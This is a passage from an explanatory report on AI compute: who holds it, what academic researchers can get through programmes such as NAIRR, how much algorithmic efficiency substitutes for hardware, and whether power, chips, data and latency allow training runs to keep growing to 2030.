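The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the three companies had 21% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the companies' share was 28%.

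Google and Meta owned about another third, but much of it went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show or, in Google's case, to customers who rented it. Epoch AI concludes that the five best-equipped AI developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies had about 80% of the computing power of large AI systems in 2025. Governments, universities and everyone else had the other 20% or so, and little of that was in universities.

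The leading companies' share could rise quickly. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After five years their share would be

20% × (4/3)^5 = 84%

Everyone else would still have about 48 times as much compute as at the start, because the total would have grown 243-fold.

### What a university group can apply for

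The main American scheme for providing compute to AI researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. The spending bill for fiscal 2026 included $30 million for it, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. The largest cloud companies planned about $690 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 23,000 times as much.

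The comparison exaggerates the difference in what researchers get. Cloud companies build data centres mostly for paying customers, while more than 25 private partners contribute to NAIRR on top of its federal budget. NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs in 2026, and it is spending $75 million, with another $77 million from Nvidia, on a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open scientific models. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI of all kinds, which is still only about a thousandth of the cloud companies' spending.

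A university group can ask NAIRR for computing time, datasets, AI models and software, and training in how to use them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one project in which researchers are training a model on more than 134 million images to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases.

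NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. It is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with a single national portal. The money pays for staff and coordination, so it adds few chips. A bill to establish NAIRR in law passed the House Science Committee 29 to 0.

Researchers can also apply to ACCESS, an older NSF programme that shares out time on national computers. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. Its current funding ends in 2027. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of users of these national resources between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

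European governments have built public machines too. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER, which Germany runs with the European Union, has about 24,000 chips of the same type. Each chip is roughly as powerful as an H100, so the two machines together had less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power, and scientists in many fields share them.

### What researchers said in 2022

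Gelles and colleagues at CSET surveyed American AI researchers to test whether academics see compute as their main problem, as its uneven distribution would suggest. Their list included about 27,000 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and about 3,900 people with AI jobs in industry. Fewer than 2% of them responded, most in June 2022. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked at universities.

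The survey asked about the same resources in several ways, since people may call everything important until they have to choose:

| | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if their budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

Academics had spent less money on compute than industry researchers, but reported using GPUs for a similar number of hours in their most demanding project. This is only limited evidence of equal access, because the survey did not ask which GPUs people used, and an hour on an old one counted the same as an hour on the best one available.

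Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were more worried than others about getting enough in future, and more often changed their plans because they lacked it. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried group.

The most likely explanation is that researchers choose projects they have enough compute for. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they had expected much more concern about compute, and concluded that academics without much of it had settled into subfields that did not need it. One respondent avoided projects that needed more compute and wrote that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

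A researcher who gave up on training large models years ago and now studies small ones would truthfully report few problems with compute. Moravec's colleagues may have adapted similarly during the decades when their programs ran at 1 MIPS. The survey is good evidence that most researchers could do useful work with the compute they had, but it can't show what they would have worked on with a hundred times as much.

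CSET warned that large public computing programmes could widen inequalities, because the people best prepared to use them already use a lot of compute. When asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Grants are more flexible because researchers can spend them on either people or machines.

### What has changed since

The survey came just before AI research turned towards large language models. Hao and colleagues found that 2% of the papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 were about foundation models, rising to 35% in 2024. Gelles and colleagues had concluded that a compute shortage affected a small minority of researchers, mainly those working on such models, but that group has since become a large part of the field.

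The number of GPUs per project has changed much less. In every year, most of the projects that Hao and colleagues studied used between one and eight. They also surveyed 229 lead authors about their papers. Where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often because it left out some experiments, and 15% had used fewer. Published figures therefore tend to understate how many GPUs a project uses.

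Most academics cannot afford to rent compute. In the 2024 survey that found the typical figure of four GPUs, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) says that public clouds could meet the needs of leading research but are usually too expensive.

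Grants have become harder to win too. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but it made fewer awards, and the share of proposals it funded fell to 19%, from 26% before. Among American computing departments with doctoral programmes, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. These figures, also from *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cover all computing research, not only AI, but they suggest that the gap between universities is growing, as well as the gap between universities and companies.

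### One training run and one grant

Pythia-1B is a small open language model that the non-profit group EleutherAI built for researchers to study. It has about a billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training it takes

6 × 1 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^21 operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 1,250 hours for the run. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 works out to roughly $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour. Rents had risen 30% by May 2026, which brings the price to about $2.40, so the run would cost about $3,000. A university would probably pay more, since it rents far fewer chips than OpenAI.

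For comparison, NSF's 2023 call for small computing projects allowed up to $600,000 over three years. Most of a grant goes on salaries and overheads. A group that could spend a tenth of the maximum grant on compute would have $20,000 a year.

| Training run | Operations | Rent at $2.40 an hour | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.8 × 10^21 | $3,000 | 13 days |
| Ten times the weights and ten times the text | 1.8 × 10^23 | $300,000 | 3.6 years |
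| A leading model of 2026 | 10^26 | $167 million | 2,000 years |

The group could afford to train Pythia-1B six times a year, which is enough for a modest set of experiments. Each run would cost less than two days of AI use by the median OpenAI researcher. But training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, even once, would take half of the whole grant, and would still use less compute than training GPT-3 did in 2020.

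NAIRR's budget does little to change this. If $30 million were split equally among 900 teams, each could rent fewer than two H100s for a year. A programme of this size can help many groups run small experiments or a few groups run medium-sized ones, but it cannot pay for even one training run of 10^26 operations.

### Does the gap matter?

Much good research needs little compute. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 foundation-model papers led by academics and 1,425 led by industry researchers. Only 13% of the papers were about pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, while nearly half were about running finished models. At one conference, rejected papers used slightly fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups' GPU counts overlapped heavily.

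More compute seems to increase a paper's influence. Hao and colleagues found a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one between citations and total computing power, which also reflects how good the chips are. Well-equipped institutions also tend to have well-known researchers, which may explain some of the extra citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, argues against a simple link between compute and influence.

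Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia that year. If a question can be answered only by training a very large model, companies decide whether anyone investigates it. One respondent to the survey by Gelles and colleagues complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

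Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap in what models can do will close anyway. Their "meek" models are those that developers train on a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for the error of a model trained with compute C:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no model can remove.

Suppose a researcher and a company both start with $1,000. The researcher spends the same amount on every new model, but better chips make each dollar go 1.4 times as far every year and better training methods make it go 2.8 times as far. The researcher's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The company gets the same benefits and also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The table gives the part of the error that compute can still remove:

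| Year | Researcher | Company | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the company has little error left to remove. With an older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years. By year 20 the company would have to spend more than $100 trillion on one model, roughly the world's annual output, so its spending would have to slow long before then. The difference would still shrink, since Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth in spending after five years had little effect on it.

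But the ratio in the last column keeps growing, so whether the researcher catches up depends on which measure matters. If both models summarize a document well enough, nobody will care that one makes slightly fewer errors. On a long task that a single mistake can ruin, a model with a seventh of the errors might manage about seven times as many steps. Gundlach and colleagues found a mild version of this effect when they modelled tasks that required several correct answers in a row. The company's advantage lasted longer on those tasks.

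The evidence so far is more encouraging for researchers who use models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had converged quickly. When they used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though they called the data inconclusive. A test with a maximum score makes convergence look more complete than it is, since the best models cannot score above 100%.

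The argument also assumes that everyone trains models on the same kind of text with the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond imitating people. Leading developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and they don't publish all of their methods.

The convergence helps researchers who mainly need a good model to work with, such as a biologist sorting through thousands of papers. It helps much less for someone studying how training changes the most capable models, who needs either the compute to train one or a company willing to share its own model. Academics already depend on such sharing. Llama models, which Meta trained and released, appeared most often in the papers Hao and colleagues reviewed.

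## Can more efficient methods make up for scarce hardware?

Better methods have cut the compute needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of roughly six each year, although estimates range from no saving to a factor of fifty. Researchers with a fixed budget can therefore do more, but total demand for compute has kept growing because developers use the saved compute for better models and more experiments. It is unclear whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for a shortage of chips. A study of four AI companies reached opposite conclusions depending on how it counted research compute.

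### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that trains an equally good model with a third of the operations is three times as efficient. Effective compute combines efficiency with hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method needs a third as many operations as the old one to get the same result, a laboratory using it on 1,000 chips has as much effective compute as one using the old method on 3,000. Lower-precision arithmetic does not count as algorithmic efficiency here, because it reduces the computing resources each operation needs without reducing the number of operations.

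### Measuring efficiency from benchmark scores

Researchers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks, but leading models soon score close to the maximum on most of them, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the difficulty D of the test:

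score = S(a × (C − D))

*S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models took several of the tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common. It estimates the capability of GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65.

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues used the formula

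C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

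e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly saving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

If compute does little for capability, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the saving in compute would be four- or fivefold.

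The estimate covers only the compute used to train the final model, not the experiments behind the methods or the compute needed to run the model afterwards. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Some of the apparent saving in training is therefore offset by extra inference, and a provider with millions of users may need more chips for such a model than for an older one.

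### Kaplan's account

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His main evidence was that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with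 149 for o3.

These comparisons show that developers can improve a model a great deal without improving its pretraining. The improvement still requires compute, however, because reinforcement learning uses it too. The total of 10^26 operations is stronger evidence because it includes reinforcement learning.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues offers a rough check on the word "dominated". Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold, effective compute grew about 26-fold. Efficiency's share of that growth, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply, was

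ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4.3) = 55%

Methods' share is 49% with the Llama 2 value and 67% with the Llama 3.1 value. If public estimates of training compute for 2026 are three times too high, compute has grown more slowly since 2024 than those estimates imply, and the central estimate of methods' share for those two years rises to about two-thirds. Methods probably contributed more than compute, but "dominated" is a strong word when their share could be about half.

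*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of Claude's recent improvement to better algorithms, which let models reach a higher level with the same compute or less. But McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网. If he is right, other developers would need more compute for the same result.

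Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company needs to run many experiments to find a method that lets a single training run use little compute.

Progress in pretraining may have sped up in 2026, based on OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on program code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, and the loss figures alone don't show how much of the faster fall came from better methods rather than larger training runs.

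### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also save compute by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt could use the chip for up to 40 hours.

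Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same budget but no AI help in designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40.

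Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

Each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so Opus 5.5 saved time on the same hardware. The result does not mean that a laboratory using it needs fewer than half as many chips. A researcher who needs 64 chips to hold a large model still needs all 64, but could finish with them sooner. The saving might be different on a larger cluster, where a researcher can run more experiments at once but does not get more chances to learn from one result before planning the next.

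The 2.3 figure also leaves out the compute that Opus 5.5 used to think. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the H100 at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours on the H100 cost $100, so at least $182 was spent on running AI models. Cutting the 40 hours to 17 saves less than $60. On tasks this small, the AI models may use more compute than the better experiments save, although part of the $182 paid for the coding agent, which the experts also used. The cost of thinking would hardly matter for experiments that cost $1 million.

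The larger saving was in people. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary research. The tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which frontier researchers rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this weakness is not unique to the models.

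TasteVal also gave every participant the problem to solve. Choosing the problem can matter more, because well-designed experiments on a useless question waste all their compute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

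### Does efficiency lower demand?

More efficient methods lead to extra use, which cancels some of the saving (the rebound effect). If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, as in the Jevons paradox.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a year and each takes one unit of compute. A new method halves the compute per experiment, so each experiment costs half as much. If c is the new cost as a fraction of the old one, the number of experiments the laboratory wants is

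N = 100 × c^(−e)

where e measures how strongly it responds to cost.

| e | Experiments | Compute used | Share of the saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 183% |

If e = 1.5, halving the compute each experiment needs makes the laboratory want to run nearly three times as many experiments, so it needs 41% more compute than before. A researcher who always spends all of a fixed grant has e = 1. The new method doubles the number of experiments that researcher can run but frees no chips for anyone else.

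AI companies probably face a price elasticity of demand (e) above 1. The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold in two years, yet total spending rose. Lower prices may not explain all of that rise, because models also improved over the same period and many people were using them for the first time.

The effect may also depend on what becomes more efficient. In Hao and Merrill's model of a profit-seeking developer, methods that get more out of each token of text raise the most profitable training budget, as long as text is plentiful, but methods that get more out of each weight lower it.

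If chip supply is fixed, as it nearly is for a year or two, extra demand raises the price. Suppose every laboratory has e = 1.5 and the new method halves the compute for every experiment. At the old price they would want 41% more compute than exists, so the price rises until demand falls back to the supply. It has to rise by a factor of

1.41^(1 / 1.5) = 1.26

An experiment with the new method then costs 63% of what it used to, so most researchers still gain. But a researcher whose work cannot use the method pays 26% more for the same computation. For example, a climate scientist who rents GPUs for simulations gets nothing from a better way to train language models but still pays the higher price.

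### Can researchers replace compute?

A laboratory that cannot get more chips might hire more people, or run AI agents, to plan experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If laboratories use 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function, which is the kind of formula that Hanson found missing from Moravec's argument in 1998. With compute K, labour L and elasticity s, research output is

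F = [g × K^((s−1)/s) + (1 − g) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where g sets the relative importance of compute. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^g × L^(1−g). The table assumes that g is 0.5 and that compute, labour and output all start at 1.

| Elasticity | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 100× the labour | Labour needed to replace half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | No amount is enough |
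| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 2× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 1.7× |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is below 1, compute limits research no matter how many researchers there are. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million researchers could not quite double the output of one. If the elasticity is above 1, output can keep growing without new chips, and a laboratory that loses half its compute can make up for it by hiring 70% more people.

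Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

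But research needs more compute as the leading models grow, because some ideas must be tested at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing a company's total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They found an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

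Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data cannot show how companies trade experiments for labour. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The assumption also means the 2.58 mostly reflects growth in training runs, which companies enlarged both because compute was cheap and because bigger models worked better. That probably makes compute and labour look more interchangeable than they are.

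Other work mostly assumes a value for the elasticity between compute and labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1 in its main model and tests other values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value below 1, but for the elasticity between research tasks. In that model, tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest, so running more copies of an AI helps less than making it capable of the remaining tasks.

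Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula with an elasticity of 1:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up 2.1-fold if compute stays the same and fourfold if compute also quadruples. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company had good reason to expand its research compute to match its more productive researchers, which would bring AI's share below 50%. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

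Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so a laboratory that replaces experiments with AI agents is partly moving compute from one use to another. In one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, making Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency estimate ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

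### Do better methods depend on large experiments?

Some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. A laboratory limited to small experiments might test such a method and reject it. Because compute and methods improved together, past estimates of the gains from better methods may also include gains that were possible only with more compute.

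The same paper suggests several ways around a shortage of experimental compute. Researchers could get better at predicting large results from small experiments, or use approaches that need less computation. Some improvements to algorithms need no experiments.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that dependence on scale would slow progress if compute stopped growing, but expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow only a little in that time, so growth in compute can inflate the measured gains only slightly. This argument does not apply to outside estimates that span several years, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

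Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains directly for small training runs. They combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations, about seven hours' work for one H100. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

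That is far below sixfold a year. Patel and Han studied only pretraining and public methods, and tested their models on fairly easy questions, so they would have missed gains from reinforcement learning and from companies' secret methods. Dependence on scale could explain some of the remaining gap.

The difference matters a great deal to a small laboratory. At $2.40 an hour per chip, the chips for a training run the size of GPT-3's would cost about $520,000. If the 44-fold gain also holds for runs of that size, a university group could now get a similar model for about $12,000, which is within the $20,000 yearly compute budget from the earlier example. Sixfold gains every year for six years would cut the cost to $11 and the run to less than five hours on one chip, which is hard to believe. A group that relies on public methods should expect the compute it needs for a given result to fall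 by about half each year.

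## Can supply keep growing to 2030 and beyond?

The supply of AI compute can probably keep growing quickly until about 2030 if companies keep raising their budgets. Training runs could by then reach 2 × 10^29 operations, about 200 times the highest estimate for any model released by late 2026. But spending cannot outgrow the world economy for long. Once spending levels off, supply growth will slow from about 2.5-fold a year towards the 30% to 40% a year that comes from better hardware.

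### Four limits on the largest training run

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could go on quadrupling every year until 2030. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10^25 operations, and six more years of fourfold growth gives

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 = 2 × 10^29

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that electric power, chip production, data and the speed of a training step would each allow. It did not try to determine whether companies would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

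An H100 needs about 1,700 watts once its share of the cooling and other equipment is included. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 of these chips, so it needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

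27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5,600 megawatts

or about 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

A single site with 1 to 5 GW could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. A company could also spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of the 2030 total going to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was 2 to 45 GW.

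Spreading a training run across sites is practical because each site can process its own share of the text and exchange only the resulting adjustments to the weights. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the signals for each exchange would travel for only about a tenth of a second.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 because computation per dollar improves faster than computation per watt. Delays are a bigger problem than cost. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, new power plants wait an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive.

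The second limit is chips. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year, about as fast as manufacturers had been expanding packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In its middle estimate, one company could put 100 million H100-equivalents into a single run, five times as many as the run would need.

The limit on data follows from the earlier formula for training compute, C = 6 × n × d. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens (d) per weight (n), so

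C = 0.3 × d²

The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI thought images and video could supply the rest. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, they add 440 trillion tokens. The figure of 22 is little more than a guess, with a range from 2 to 290. Models can also write training text, but writing enough of it might take as much compute as the training itself.

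The last limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, is the minimum time a training step takes. Developers feed the text to a model in batches and adjust the weights after each one. Work on the next batch can't start until the weights are adjusted, so extra chips can't process it in advance. Each batch passes through all the model's layers, its successive stages of calculation, and back again. In a very large cluster, this takes at least 0.0004 seconds per layer, including the time chips need to exchange results.

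Suppose a model has 600 layers and trains on 820 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, the size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have used:

820 trillion / 60 million = 14 million batches

14 million × 600 × 0.0004 seconds = 3.4 million seconds

That is 39 days, so the wall would not stop this run, but it would stop much larger ones, which need both more batches and more layers.

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) |
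|---|---|
| Power, with several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The tightest limit determines how large a training run can be. Epoch AI considered the four limits together and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, with power likely to run short first and chips second. The past trend could therefore just about continue to 2030.

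### What had happened by late 2026

| | Expected in 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | About 9 × 10^26 operations by September 2026, on trend | 9.4 × 10^26, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
| Computing power of new chips | Growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. New Carlisle in Indiana, an earlier record-holder, had about 1.1 GW |
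| Advanced logic wafers | Unlikely to be the main limit | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines full |
| Length of training runs | About seven months by 2030 | About two months, as of 2025 |

The first three rows support the forecast. But GPT-6 Astra's figure is an outside estimate, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, or sixfold a year from 10^26.

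The last row is a serious problem for the power estimate. Epoch AI noted in *AI in 2030*, its 2025 successor to this analysis, that leading training runs seemed to have settled at around two months. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. If runs stay that short, the power needed for 2 × 10^29 operations rises from 6 GW to 17 GW, about twice what Epoch AI had expected the best-supplied company to have. Training with 4-bit numbers might halve the power needed, if the models stayed accurate enough.

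Epoch AI also assumed in 2024 that a company could put 80% of its chips into one training run. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have taken about a seventh of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. If companies keep using most of their chips for customers and experiments, no one may attempt a run of 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030, even if it is possible.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached much the same conclusion as the earlier report. On current trends, Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters that cost about $200 billion and need about 10 GW of power. Epoch AI was less worried about data than before, because reasoning training needs little human text. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, generated trillions of tokens of training data from tens of millions of tokens written by people. Epoch AI considered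 investment the largest uncertainty.

The same report contains figures that suggest the trend cannot last much beyond 2030. A leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and total capacity only 2.3-fold. If runs get no longer, after five years a single run would use

2.5% × (4 / 2.3)^5 = 40%

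of the world's capacity at the lower rate, and more than all of it at the higher one. Total capacity has been growing faster than that, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would keep the share between 7% and 20%. But additions have slowed to 2.5-fold growth since 2024, and the total will follow if that continues.

### Extrapolating from the largest machines

Another way to forecast supply is to extrapolate from the machines companies have already built. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a dataset of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and calculated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The number of chips in these leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year, their hardware cost 1.9-fold and their power needs twofold. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. If those rates continued from there, a leading system in June 2030 would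 have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power.

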